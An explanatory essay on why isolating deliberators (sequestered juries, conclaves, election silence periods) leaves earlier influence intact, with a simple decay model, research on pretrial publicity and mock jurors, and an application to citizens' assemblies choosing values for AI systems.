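# Why isolating deliberators in the final phase leaves earlier influence untouched

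## What sequestration, conclaves and silence periods control

Jury sequestration, the papal conclave and the pre-election silence period protect a decision by limiting contact between the people who make it and the people who might want to sway them. A court lodges jurors in a hotel, the Vatican shuts cardinals into the Sistine Chapel, and many countries halt campaigning a day or two before a vote. In each case the isolation covers only a final period, the closed stage. Deliberators bring earlier influence with them, meaning anything that shaped their beliefs or values before that stage. Courts have long worried about this because jurors read the news before they are summoned. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence, because developers have begun asking citizens what values AI systems should follow, and many citizens have used such systems for years.

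### The three rules

Sequestration means keeping a jury apart from the public and the news during a trial or its deliberations. American judges can order it at their discretion but are supposed to do so sparingly. Castillo (2026), in *Manual on Recurring Issues in Criminal Trials*, a guide for federal judges, calls it burdensome and reserves it for cases where no alternative is available or practical. A judge may instead let jurors go home at night, warn them not to discuss the case, and ask them the next morning whether they obeyed. Gesell (1989), in *United States v. North*, set the terms of full sequestration for the trial of Oliver North, a former White House aide charged over the Iran-Contra affair. US marshals were to hold the jurors from the end of the judge's instructions on the law until deliberations finished. Jurors could telephone only their immediate family, through a marshal.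 The marshals were also to cut every mention of the trial out of the newspapers, keep jurors away from newscasts likely to cover it, screen their mail and supervise family visits. Isolation for a whole trial is rarer still. According to the U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, the Brooklyn federal courthouse has had one anonymous and fully sequestered jury in its history, for the trial of the Mafia boss John Gotti.

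The conclave is stricter. Cardinals who were under eighty when the papacy fell vacant elect the next pope, under rules that John Paul II set in the Vatican's *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996) and Benedict XVI later amended. From the start of the election until the public announcement of the result, electors may not write to, telephone or talk with anyone outside, except in an emergency that a committee of cardinals has confirmed. They may not read newspapers, listen to the radio or watch television. Anyone else in Vatican City who meets an elector must not speak to him, and technicians check the chapel for hidden recording and transmitting equipment. The closed stage has no fixed length, since voting continues until one candidate has two thirds of the votes. It normally starts fifteen to twenty days after the vacancy begins, because the cardinals wait for absent colleagues. Pope Francis died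 on 21 April 2025, and McLellan (2025), in *In final pre-conclave meetings, cardinals discuss war, dialogue*, reported that the conclave was due to open on 7 May and that electors would leave their mobile phones in their residences.

A silence period bans campaigning just before and during a vote. For Cyprus's parliamentary election in May 2026, it began at midnight on Friday and covered Saturday and Sunday, the day of the vote, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Election campaigning ends ahead of Sunday's parliamentary vote* (2026). The law barred rallies, political advertisements and statements about the election, including advertising on social media and apps, and left announcements to the returning officer. Silence periods in Europe usually last one day, and the Venice Commission's *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* describes their purpose as letting voters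 "absorb and digest" what they heard in the campaign. India's lasts 48 hours, according to India Today's *'Silence please'*, and the ACE Project, an online reference on running elections, lists three days for Indonesia. Denmark and the United Kingdom have no general silence period.

Sequestration and the conclave confine the deliberators, while a silence period mostly restrains campaigners and publishers. Voters can still talk to their families, use their phones and reread campaign leaflets. The authorities want them to spend the day thinking over the campaign, so the objection that earlier influence survives is weaker against a silence period than against sequestering a jury, unless some of that influence was improper.

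### One timeline

All three institutions fit a single sequence, though not quite in the same order.

| Stage | Jury trial | Conclave | Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of ordinary life | Future jurors form views about crime, police and courts | Future electors form views about the Church; no plans or vote promises about the succession behind a living pope's back | Voters form loyalties and values |
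| News about the matter | Pretrial publicity | The vacancy, then fifteen to twenty days of waiting; electors may exchange views but not promise votes | The campaign |
| Choice of the deciders | Questioning of the jury pool | Already over: popes appointed the cardinals earlier | No selection: every eligible citizen may vote |
| Closed stage | Isolation begins after the jurors' oath at the earliest, sometimes only with deliberations | Isolation begins with the election itself | Silence begins, usually a day before polling |
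| Decision | Verdict | Two-thirds vote | Ballot |

The conclave rules also cover conduct before the cardinals are isolated. John Paul II forbade anyone to plan the succession during a pope's lifetime without consulting that pope, and he declared any pact to give or withhold a vote null and void. These bans concern commitments, however, and the same Vatican text expressly allows the exchange of views during the vacancy. The pope could only urge the cardinals not to be guided by friendship, aversion or "the suggestions of the mass media".

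Of the three, only the jury system screens the people who will decide and dismisses those found unsuitable. John Paul II ruled that nobody may exclude a cardinal elector "for any reason or pretext", and questioning voters about what they had read would soon undermine democracy.

### The tools courts add

Courts screen potential jurors because sequestration starts too late to shield them from pretrial publicity, the news and comment about a case that appear before the trial. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let a judge gag the press before a murder trial. It noted that sequestration "insulates jurors only after they are sworn".

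Voir dire is the questioning under oath of the jury pool, the people summoned as potential jurors, to find those who cannot be impartial. The judge asks the questions, sometimes with the lawyers, and often starts from a written questionnaire. In the Boston Marathon bombing case, 1,373 people filled in a questionnaire with 100 questions. A challenge for cause is a request to remove a potential juror for a stated reason such as bias. Neither side faces a limit on how many it may make, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Handbook for Trial Jurors*. The judge decides each challenge and, as Castillo stresses, must not simply take a juror's word that he or she can be fair.

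A change of venue moves the trial to a place where people have seen less of the coverage. It helps only if such a place exists and the court picks it. In *Irvin v. Dowd*, a murder case that reached the Supreme Court in 1961, the trial judge moved the case to the next county, where people had seen essentially the same news. A continuance postpones the trial so that public attention can subside. In judicial instructions, the judge tells the jury to decide on the evidence presented in court and disregard everything else.

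Courts may move or delay a trial to try to weaken earlier influence before jurors are seated. They use voir dire to try to identify prospective jurors who have been influenced, and they instruct those who remain to set that influence aside.

### The argument in three claims

The case against relying on isolation is really three claims, and each could be wrong while the others hold.

First, earlier influence remains, because cutting a person off from new messages does not delete the old ones. In *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963), local television had broadcast a defendant's filmed confession for three days before the trial, and the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that any later proceedings in that community would be "a hollow formality". Experiments have also found that publicity shifts verdicts. How much this matters in practice depends on retention, the share of an influence's immediate effect that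 is still measurable after a given time. If retention falls close to zero within weeks, earlier influence has little effect on the outcome, even though the rules do nothing to remove it. In *Nebraska Press*, the Court wrote that sequestration makes it more likely that the impact of publicity will dissipate. Jurors who spend days with sworn evidence and no new headlines might well forget the earlier ones, but this is a guess about memory that needs testing.

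The second claim, displacement, is that when one stage closes, lobbying and persuasion move to a stage that is still open. A party that may not advertise on Saturday can buy more advertising on Friday, and cardinals can talk before the conclave begins. Displacement depends on the opportunities available to people who want to influence the decision, and above all on whether they know whom to approach. Cardinals are public figures for years before they vote, whereas jurors are not identified until the court draws their names. Nobody can target jurors for bribery before then, although a publicity campaign can still reach a whole county.

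The third claim is that screening is therefore necessary but may not work. If isolation leaves earlier influence in place, the remaining protection is to identify and pick deciders who have little of it or can put it aside. In *Irvin* the court called 430 people and excused 268 for fixed opinions about guilt. Of the twelve who sat, eight thought the defendant guilty but said they could be impartial. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction. American courts still rely heavily on screening, and the encyclopedia entry *Publicity in Criminal Cases* describes them as having "gone far in assuming" that questioning detects biased jurors and that the rest can ignore publicity on request. A juror may know about the case and still be acceptable, and judges presume prejudice only in extreme circumstances. The success of screening therefore depends on what courts count as disqualifying, as well as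 on how reliably they detect it.

### What isolation does achieve

Isolation blocks influence that requires contact during the last days, most clearly threats and bribes. The National Association for Court Management's *Court Security Includes Jurors* treats overnight sequestration as a defence against jury tampering and intimidation, and recommends background checks on hotel and restaurant staff. Isolation also keeps out late news. A story that breaks on the eve of a verdict may concern evidence the judge has excluded, and neither side would get a chance to answer it in court. In the North case, marshals cut such stories out of the jurors' newspapers.

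Isolation also blocks new instructions from outside. John Paul II threatened to excommunicate any elector who carried a veto into the conclave on behalf of a civil authority. Catholic monarchs had used this veto, the *exclusiva*, to try to bar candidates they disliked. The locked doors support the ban because a government or patron who has struck a bargain with a cardinal cannot find out how the ballots are going, send new orders after the third vote, or offer more. Isolation therefore weakens earlier influence that depends on continued contact, but a belief can last without it. A juror who read about a confession in March can still be influenced by it in June, even if nobody mentions it again.

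### Why the question arises for AI

An AI system's alignment target is the set of values, preferences or instructions that its developers build it to follow. There is a serious argument that experts should not choose it alone. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about which reasons matter and how much, so no expert can prove that one set of values is the right one. Giving everyone affected a say might provide a political justification where a theoretical one is missing, but Steingrüber and Baum doubt that public input is enough by itself and lean towards combining it with expert judgment.

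AI developers have already tried involving the public. Anthropic trained a model on principles written by about a thousand Americans, a project the Collective Intelligence Project lists in its *Alignment Assemblies*. Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley?* reports that OpenAI put out a call for democratic inputs to AI. A speech in the Taiwanese transcript archive SayIt mentions four alignment assemblies, the later ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments have long used citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study a public question and make recommendations. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 worldwide, including those run by other organisations. The forum post *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that such assemblies are well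 suited to setting values for AI, but not to diagnosing a technical failure.

The people in the room may have formed some of their views with the help of the AI systems whose values they are choosing. Condorcet's jury theorem is a classic argument for asking large numbers of people. If each voter is right with a probability above one half, and voters judge independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never meet these conditions. Voters who have all consulted the same few AI models would probably share some mistakes, and adding more such voters would not cancel them out.

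The counterpart of sequestration would be deliberation without AI. While the assembly sits, members would consult no AI model, and organisers would use none to brief them, summarise their discussions or draft their conclusions. This would do roughly what the marshals did for the North jury, since no model could steer the discussion while members were debating rules for AI models. It would go against current practice, because organisers are experimenting with AI for transcription, translation and summaries, and developers are building AI tools to lead small-group discussion.

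DemocracyNext borrows a test for such tools from the complexity scientist David Krakauer, which is whether the human capacity persists once the tool is taken away, as arithmetic does after training on an abacus. The test concerns skills, but opinions can also persist after the tool is gone. There may also be no uninfluenced opinion to recover. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, emphasise that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, and an assembly without AI is also such a setting. A citizen who took up ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022 would reach an assembly at the end of 2026 with four years of conversations behind them, some perhaps on the questions on the agenda, and the AI-free rule would start only on the assembly's first morning.

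## A simple model of how much influence isolation removes

How much earlier influence disappears before deliberators decide depends on how fast it fades and how long they stay isolated. The simple model here illustrates how the two combine. Its round numbers don't come from an experiment, but measurements can show which of them are realistic. Economists have long modeled advertising in the same way. *Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests* (Acharya, Grillo and colleagues, 2024) cites Nerlove and Arrow, who in 1962 described an advertiser spending money to build up a "stock of goodwill" that keeps depreciating.

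### Exposure and decay

Suppose a person meets the same source of influence every week, such as a newspaper's crime pages or an AI model. Each week's exposure adds an amount d to the influence the person already carries, measured in any unit, such as points on an opinion scale. From one week to the next, the person retains a share r of the accumulated influence and the rest fades. If the person carries S this week, next week's total is S × r + d.

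The total does not grow for ever. As it rises, so does the amount that fades each week, until the weekly loss, S × (1 − r), equals the weekly gain, d. Long exposure therefore settles at:

S = d / (1 − r)

Isolation cuts d to zero and leaves r as it was. After T weeks of isolation the person still carries:

S × r^T

The share of influence removed is 1 − r^T. It does not depend on S, so people who arrive with a lot of influence lose the same proportion of it as people who arrive with little.

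A strong influence that fades quickly, with d = 1 and r = 0.8, settles at 5, and two weeks of isolation reduce it to 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2. A weak influence that hardly fades, with d = 0.1 and r = 0.99, adds only a tenth as much each week but settles at 10, and two weeks of isolation reduce it only to 9.8. For someone subject to both, the total would fall from 15 to 13, and the weak influence's share would rise from two thirds to three quarters. Isolation therefore changes the mix of influence as well as the amount, leaving mostly the influence that took longest to build up.

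The slow influence takes longer to build up. With r = 0.8, a person gets within 10% of the ceiling in about ten weeks. With r = 0.99, this takes 229 weeks, or nearly four and a half years. If 0.99 were the right figure, a citizen with four years of weekly exposure to an AI model would be at about 8.8 out of 10. Isolation would take just as long to remove nine tenths of an influence.

| Weekly retention (r) | Removed by one day of isolation | Removed by two weeks | Time needed to remove 90% |
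|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 75% | 3 weeks |
| 0.8 | 3% | 36% | 10 weeks |
| 0.95 | 0.7% | 10% | 45 weeks |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 2% | 229 weeks |

A one-day silence period removes little of what voters have already absorbed at any of these rates. Two weeks in a hotel would remove much of the earlier influence at a rate of 0.5 but very little at 0.99.

Campaign advertising seems to belong near the top of the table. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 US presidential campaign with records of the television advertisements shown in each respondent's area, and estimated that an advertisement's effect had a half-life of about four days. The final week's advertisements contributed about as much to the result as those of the previous five weeks combined, which implies a weekly retention of roughly 0.5 in the model. In the 2006 races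 for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was only one or two days. Kalla and Broockman also warn, in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, that voters have often forgotten early persuasion by election day.

Short-lived effects can still decide a vote. When Hill and colleagues turned from surveys to county election returns, they found that an advertisement shown on the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times the impact of one shown during the preceding six weeks. Isolating deliberators for the last few days therefore removes this kind of short-lived influence.

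The effects of other material last longer, or at least less predictably. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, showed people a clip from the news channel MSNBC that favoured breaking up large technology companies. Compared with people who had watched a cooking video, viewers wanted to break up an average of 0.49 more companies straight afterwards and 0.23 more a week later, a retention of 47%. A Fox News article opposing breakups had a clear immediate effect on the same measure but almost none after a week, while the effect of a Fox article about marijuana showed no sign of fading over two weeks. These estimates are noisy, and they give no reason to expect the same r for all persuasion. Researchers have had to measure retention separately for conversations with AI models.

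### What happens when persuasion moves

In the calculations so far, the influencer stops when the closed stage begins. To see how much influence displacement can recover, we keep r at 0.8 and assume that effects add up, so that two units of persuasion in one week do twice as much as one.

An influencer who supplies one unit a week for ten weeks has 4.46 units of influence left at the decision. The last week's unit counts in full, the one before it for 0.8, and the first for only 0.13. Closing the last two weeks removes 1.8 units of influence. If the influencer doesn't move those two weeks' contributions earlier, 2.66 units remain, a loss of 40%. If the influencer moves both to the last open week, each counts for 0.64 at the decision, so the total is 3.94 and the loss is 12%. Spreading them evenly over the eight open weeks would leave 3.33, a loss of 25%.

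An influencer who had saved all ten units for the final week loses more influence. Without a ban, those units would be worth 10 at the decision. Moved to the last open week, they are worth 6.4, a loss of 36%. Moving messages earlier does not fully undo the ban, because each moved message has two more weeks to fade. The ban also reduces the late spender's influence from more than twice that of the steady spender to about 1.6 times. With r = 0.99, however, the late spender would lose only 2%, and the ban would have almost no effect.

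If effects added up in this way, every candidate would wait until the last open week to spend. Real candidates start sooner, and Acharya and colleagues offer an explanation. In their model, two candidates with fixed budgets compete for a lead in popularity that tends to decay, and each extra dollar spent in the same period adds a little less to the lead than the one before. Because of these diminishing returns, candidates would spend evenly if the lead did not decay. The faster it decays, the more steeply their spending rises towards election day. When some people vote early, candidates bring spending forward. They should respond in much the same way to a silence period, which removes the last days on which spending can have an effect.

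The arithmetic above leaves out the rival candidate, who is also part of the model. If two equally funded candidates both move their advertising from Saturday to Friday, their advertising cancels out on Friday much as it would have on Saturday. A ban affects the result more when one side had a late advantage, or when only one side has the means to act early.

Additivity itself is doubtful. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a 2025 study of 2,588 people, compared one message about climate change with three. The study found no greater total persuasion from three messages than from one, but 83% of the effect survived a week later with three messages, compared with 32% with one. The difference had disappeared by eight weeks. Extra messages in the last open week might therefore add little persuasion at first but make it last longer. They could recover less influence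 than the 12% case assumes, or a fair amount if the closed stage is short. Better evidence will be hard to get. Baum and colleagues calculated that even a stripped-down experiment comparing one exposure to Fox News with two would need more than 12,000 participants, on the generous assumption that the second exposure adds as much as the first.

### When isolation works, and what the Athenians did instead

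The organisers of a decision have little control over r in the expression S × r^T, because it depends on the message and the listener. They can lengthen the isolation period, T, but jurors have jobs and families, and few people would agree to ten weeks in a hotel, let alone four years. A short isolation period is enough if the influence fades within days. Otherwise, the organisers have to keep the initial influence, S, small before isolation begins.

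Keeping the question secret limits earlier influence. Suppose nobody knows what question the deliberators will decide until two weeks before they are isolated. A slow influence that adds 0.1 a week then reaches only 0.2 by the start of the closed stage, instead of 10. Secrecy therefore reduces slow-fading influence far more than isolation does. But it only works against persuasion aimed at that question. Someone who has come to distrust the police over many years will bring that distrust to a trial nobody could have foreseen. Secrecy is also impossible in an election or a papal conclave, where the subject is always known in advance.

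The other way is to hide who will decide, as Athenian courts did in the fourth century BC. Aristotle, in *The Athenian Constitution*, describes ten entrances to the courts, one for each tribe, with ten chests at each. Any citizen over thirty could serve unless he owed the state money or had lost his civil rights. Each juror carried a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his district and a letter marking his section, and on arrival he put it into the chest with that letter. A servant then shook up the tickets, and officials drew lots to decide who would sit and in which court.

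The officials did not know their own places in advance either. They drew one lot for the courts and another for the presiding magistrates, so that "no one may know which court he will have" (IntraText translation). To prevent tampering beforehand, the magistrate waited until the jurors had come in to draw the names of those who would count the votes and run the water-clock, which timed the speeches. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, a classicist's abstract about the lottery machines, counts three or four rounds of random selection, all meant to thwart dishonesty, and notes that some of them look redundant.

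According to Aristotle, local districts once filled certain Athenian offices by lot but began selling them, so the city drew most of those offices from the whole tribe instead. The courts also used a secret ballot. Each juror received two ballots, a pierced one for the plaintiff and a solid one for the defendant, and covered the stems with his hand so that the litigants could not see which one he put in the urn that counted. A litigant who had bribed a juror therefore could not check how he had voted.

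The size of the juries helped too. Some private suits went before 201 jurors and larger ones before 401. Suppose 6,000 men were available and a litigant bribed 100 of them. A jury of 201 drawn at random would contain three or four bribed men on average. To expect a majority from bribes alone, he would have to pay about half of the 6,000, most of whom would never hear his case.

None of this protects against persuasion that reaches everyone. If a popular speaker had turned the whole city against a defendant, every possible jury would have been hostile, because random selection changes who decides but not the average opinion of the population. A modern citizens' assembly gets the same partial protection. A company would struggle to bribe members selected late by lottery, but it could influence them without knowing their names if most of the population already used its product.

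### Where the model breaks

Real forgetting slows over time. Hill and colleagues estimated that between 5% and 10% of an advertisement's effect survived after six weeks, whereas a constant half-life of four days would leave less than 0.1%. The effect fell steeply for a few days and then levelled off. Their estimates of the half-life ranged from two to eleven days, depending on the curve they fitted.

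They explain the pattern by two ways of forming an opinion. Most people, when asked for a view, form one from whatever they remember, so the view fades as they forget. A few update a running judgment with each message and keep that judgment after forgetting the message. The first few days of isolation would then remove most of the influence that isolation can remove, and further weeks would remove little more, because the remaining influence is durable. A model with separate values of r for the influence that fades quickly and the influence that fades slowly would describe this better than a single average.

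Influence can also renew itself. If an article persuades someone to subscribe to the newspaper that printed it, or to spend more time with friends who agree with it, that person will keep getting new exposure after the original influencer stops. On the social network X, people may keep following accounts that its algorithm first showed them. Suppose that 80% of an influence survives each week and that the habits it created replace another 15%. A two-week ban on the influencer then leaves 90% of the influence, whereas full isolation, which also cuts off the newspaper and the friends, leaves 64%. Self-renewing influence is therefore a bigger problem for silence periods, which leave voters in their usual company, than for sequestered juries. An assembly that banned only AI models would fall in between, since members could still go home to the websites and friends that the models had led them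 to.

The oddest failure is the sleeper effect, in which persuasion grows after a delay. Researchers first noticed it during the Second World War, when they compared American soldiers who had seen an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not. The difference in opinion was larger nine weeks after the film than five days after it. The usual explanation is that people meet a persuasive message together with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source. Later experiments showed that participants could often still name the source when asked, but they had stopped connecting it with the argument they remembered.

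No value of r between 0 and 1 can produce this, because the model can only shrink existing influence. Producing it takes two influences that fade at different speeds. Suppose a message adds 1 and a warning about its source subtracts 1, so the net influence is zero. If 90% of the message's effect survives each week but only 60% of the warning's, then after two weeks the message adds 0.81 and the warning subtracts 0.36. Two weeks of isolation would therefore have raised the net influence from zero to 0.45.

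*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports, with an average gap of 18 days before the first delayed measurement. Over time, agreement with the message fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who had heard it from a credible source and rose by 0.08 among people who had a reason to discount it. But people who had received no message also moved by 0.08, so on average the effect of the discounted messages persisted without growing. It did grow when the reason for doubt came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the arguments. Under those conditions, agreement rose by an average of 0.25.

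Jurors may face conditions similar to those. A juror may read about a confession, find the report convincing, and learn only later that the police obtained it improperly. However, the experiments were not about trials. Nearly nine in ten of the data sets came from university students, and most of the messages concerned topics that mattered little to them.

A thorough correction may also hold up better than a hint that a source is unreliable. *Debriefing works*, a 2023 study, showed people made-up news stories, told them afterwards that the stories were false, and asked about their intentions a week later. It found no sleeper effect for any of four stories, on coffee, chilli peppers, a vaccine and contact tracing. People who had read the coffee story were slightly less inclined to drink more coffee than people who had never seen it. Even emotional messages usually fade. *When guilt works*,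 a 2023 meta-analysis of appeals to guilt, found weaker effects after a delay. A longer closed stage will help at least a little against most influences. The main exception is a convincing story that a juror had only partly unlearned before that stage began.

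## Experiments on mock jurors who saw publicity before the trial

Psychologists have studied how much news about a case sways the people who judge it since the 1960s. They can't expose real jurors to publicity, so most use mock jurors, research participants who judge a simulated or recorded trial. These experiments are a good test of whether earlier influence survives later isolation, because a laboratory session isolates jurors about as well as possible. Participants typically see no news of the case between the opening statements and the verdict, so any effect of publicity must come from what they saw before the trial.

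### The standard experiment

Christine Ruva, a psychologist who has run many of these experiments, reviews the method in a chapter of Miller and Bornstein's *Advances in Psychology and Law* (2018). Researchers assign some participants to read articles about a case and others to read unrelated news. The articles about the case usually make the defendant look guilty, for instance by reporting a confession or a criminal record. Days or weeks later, all participants read or watch the same trial, which may be a written transcript, a re-enactment or edited footage from a real courtroom. Each participant then gives a verdict and often rates the defendant's guilt on a scale. In some experiments, participants also deliberate in groups. If participants were randomly assigned their articles and all saw the same evidence, researchers can attribute a difference in verdicts to the articles.

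Locatelli's *Personal Beliefs and Public Print* (2011), a dissertation on publicity and jurors' attitudes, describes two unusually realistic early experiments, published by Padawer-Singer and Barton in 1975. They drew participants at random from New York's jury pools, brought them to a courtroom and formed juries of twelve. Half the juries read that the defendant had a criminal record and had confessed. In the first experiment, many juries failed to agree, but individual jurors who had read this voted guilty more often. In the second, juries had more time to deliberate, and those that had read this were more likely to convict.

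### How large the effect is

Steblay and colleagues published an early meta-analysis of research on pretrial publicity in 1999. According to Ruva, it pooled 44 tests from 23 studies with 5,755 participants and found that people exposed to negative publicity were more likely to judge the defendant guilty. The effect was largest in judgments made before the trial but persisted in verdicts given both before and after deliberation. It was also larger when the publicity was real, when it contained several kinds of damaging information and, more surprisingly, when more time passed between exposure and decision. The last result need not mean that publicity gains force with age, because the analysis included surveys of people living near real cases. These surveys found larger effects than laboratory simulations did, and the people surveyed may have followed the news for months.

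Locatelli and two colleagues later pooled 99 studies and separated judgments made before the trial from those made after it. They measured the effect of publicity as a correlation, r, which is 0 when publicity makes no difference and 1 when it fully determines the judgment. The average r was 0.323 across 37 measurements before the trial and 0.163 across 68 measurements after it, the latter with a 95% confidence interval from 0.118 to 0.207.

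If half of all participants convict across two equally large groups, one exposed to publicity and one not, an r of 0.163 corresponds to conviction rates of about 58% in the exposed group and 42% in the other. An r of 0.323 corresponds to about 66% and 34%. Hearing a trial therefore seems to remove about half of the effect, though this comparison is rough because the two averages come partly from different studies. The reduction also doesn't measure forgetting, since the trial evidence gives participants new reasons to change their minds.

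The effect also varied widely between studies. Locatelli and colleagues estimated that the true effect after a trial would lie between -0.222 and 0.550 in 95% of studies, so an experiment that finds no effect, or even a reversal, is unsurprising. Effects tended to be larger in homicide cases and smaller in cases about sex offences or non-violent crimes. They were largest where the evidence was moderately strong, which fits an old idea that jurors fall back on outside information when the evidence doesn't settle the case. More realistic presentations of the trial produced smaller effects, which is some reason to expect a smaller effect in a real courtroom than in the average experiment.

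A Purdue University master's thesis, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, analysed 98 effects and found that coverage hostile to defendants raised perceptions of guilt, while favourable coverage lowered them. The size of the effect again depended on the type of crime and the delay, but also on whether the researchers counted individual jurors or whole juries, and on what the comparison group had read. Results also differed between published and unpublished studies, so relying on journal articles alone could be misleading.

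### Publicity for either side

Most experimenters have asked whether publicity harms defendants. Ruva and Coy, in *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me* (2020), also tested publicity that harms the prosecution, and they varied who sat together on a jury. They recruited 495 psychology students and formed 96 juries of four to six people. In the real case they used, a babysitter named Debra Cummings was accused of killing a nine-month-old boy in her care, and she said he had fallen off a couch while she made his lunch.

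About two thirds of the participants read six articles about the case. One set of articles mentioned that another child had died in Cummings's care. The other set reported that the boy's parents had a criminal past and had shown little concern about his injuries. The rest of the participants read unrelated crime stories. A week later, all participants watched a 21-minute video edited from footage of the trial, with testimony from four doctors, the parents, the defendant and her sister. They gave individual verdicts, deliberated for up to 25 minutes and gave their verdicts again.

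Ruva and Coy divided the juries into six types, with sixteen juries of each. In three types, everyone had read the same material: articles against Cummings, articles against the prosecution, or nothing about the case. The other three mixed two of these groups in roughly equal numbers. Before deliberation, jurors tended to favor the side their articles favored. Those who had read about the other child's death were the most likely to vote guilty, and those who had read about the parents were the least likely.

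The verdicts of whole juries were more lopsided. In the University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt*, every jury whose members had all read the articles against the prosecution found Cummings not guilty. Of the sixteen juries whose members had all read the articles against her, only six (38%) convicted. Only the first group showed a statistically significant bias from publicity. The articles about the parents may have been so powerful because they gave jurors another culprit and a complete story of how the child died.

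Ruva's review lists some experiments in which favourable publicity had the stronger effect and others in which unfavourable publicity did. The evidence against Cummings may have made it easier for jurors to doubt her guilt than to be certain of it. She was acquitted at her actual retrial in 1994.

Students who read six articles for extra credit are in a very different position from residents of a city following a scandal. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014), in *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, created more realistic conditions with a shadow jury, a group of outsiders who follow a real trial and give their own verdict. The defendants were New York police officers charged over the death of Sean Bell, who was killed when officers fired fifty shots at his car. The 115 participants in New York had been free to follow the coverage since the shooting, about fourteen months before the trial.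 Another 156 participants, in Boston, had mostly never heard of the case, and read five or ten articles slanted towards one side two weeks before the trial began.

Both groups took part online in six sessions over ten weeks and received testimony from the actual trial. Among New Yorkers the researchers classed as pro-prosecution, 72.4% found the officers guilty on at least one count, compared with 40.6% of those classed as pro-defence. In Boston the figures were 62.8% and 40%. The gap was present after the opening statements and persisted through the evidence, the closing arguments and the judge's instructions. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014), the full account of the study, also found stronger bias among participants who had seen more publicity.

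The Boston group provides better evidence of cause and effect than the New York group, because the researchers decided which articles the Boston participants read. New Yorkers chose their own coverage, and a person who already distrusted the police may have sought out articles that blamed the officers. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod also take the New York result as a sign that the effect of publicity lasts for more than a year. But New Yorkers could have kept reading about the case until the trial began, so some of what influenced them may have been only days old.

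### How publicity works inside a sealed jury

Jurors form a leaning as they listen to testimony, and then tend to hear new evidence as favouring the side that is already ahead. Psychologists call this predecisional distortion. Hope, Memon and McGeorge (2004), in *Understanding pretrial publicity*, looked for it among 116 students who were eligible for jury service. Those who had read negative publicity convicted more often and distorted the testimony further in the prosecution's favour. In the statistical analysis, this distortion accounted for the effect of the publicity on verdicts. The analysis can't fully settle which came first, because the researchers controlled what people read but not how they interpreted the witnesses. Some jurors may have made up their minds and then rated the testimony to match.

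Favourable publicity also influences mock jurors. Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough, in *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, showed participants a murder trial a week after they had read about it. According to Ruva's review, those who had read positive stories about the defendant distorted the evidence in favour of the defence and were less likely to convict.

If an early leaning affects how people judge later information, the order in which they meet the two sides should matter too. In *Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors’ Decisions and Predecisional Distortion*, Ruva, Mayes and colleagues gave participants eight stories over ten to twelve days. Those who read the negative stories first and the positive ones afterwards reached verdicts much like those of participants who read only negative stories. In a later experiment by Ruva and colleagues, however, ratings of guilt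 followed whichever side participants had read last.

Sequestration can't prevent distortion, because what jurors distort is the testimony itself. Distortion can make the influence of publicity grow after isolation begins, whereas in the simple model of decay it could only shrink. Suppose, as an invented example, that each witness increases a juror's existing leaning by a twentieth. Ten witnesses whose testimony is evenly balanced would then turn a leaning of 1 into one of about 1.6, even if the juror had by then forgotten the article that started it. Research that Ruva cites found that distortion increases during a trial as jurors become more confident about which side will win. On average, the evidence still reduces the influence of publicity, as the fall in r from 0.323 to 0.163 suggests. Distortion may be one reason the reduction isn't larger.

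Jurors may also mistake a newspaper report for sworn testimony, because people often remember a fact but forget where they learned it. In *Negative and Positive Pretrial Publicity Affect Juror Memory and Decision Making* (Ruva and McEvoy, 2008), participants read articles and watched a videotaped murder trial five days later. They then had to say whether particular pieces of information came from the trial or from the news. Those who had read publicity attributed some of it to the trial.

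Half of the participants gave their verdicts and took the memory test right after the trial, and the other half did so two days later. The delay increased memory errors but did not change ratings of guilt. If publicity swayed jurors mainly by confusing them about sources, more confusion should have meant more bias. Ruva and McEvoy found better support for the idea that publicity sways jurors by changing their impressions of the defendant's credibility and of the lawyers. So although publicity causes source errors, these are perhaps a minor cause of biased verdicts.

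They are still a problem for anyone who relies on isolation. A juror who honestly tries to decide on the evidence alone will include a newspaper's claim if he or she remembers a witness making it. Days in a hotel give jurors more time to forget where a claim came from, much as in the sleeper effect. The other jurors may not catch the mistake. In a 2007 experiment that Locatelli describes, jurors who had read publicity mistook it for trial evidence if they had deliberated, but not if they had instead listed the facts of the trial on their own.

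Deliberation can also pass a bias to people who never saw the publicity. In Ruva and Coy's mixed juries, jurors who had read nothing about the Cummings case moved towards acquittal when they sat with people who had read the articles against the prosecution. The University of South Florida reports that 81% of votes in this setting were not guilty. In juries where everyone had read those articles, discussion made jurors who already favoured acquittal favour it more strongly, a pattern known as group polarisation.

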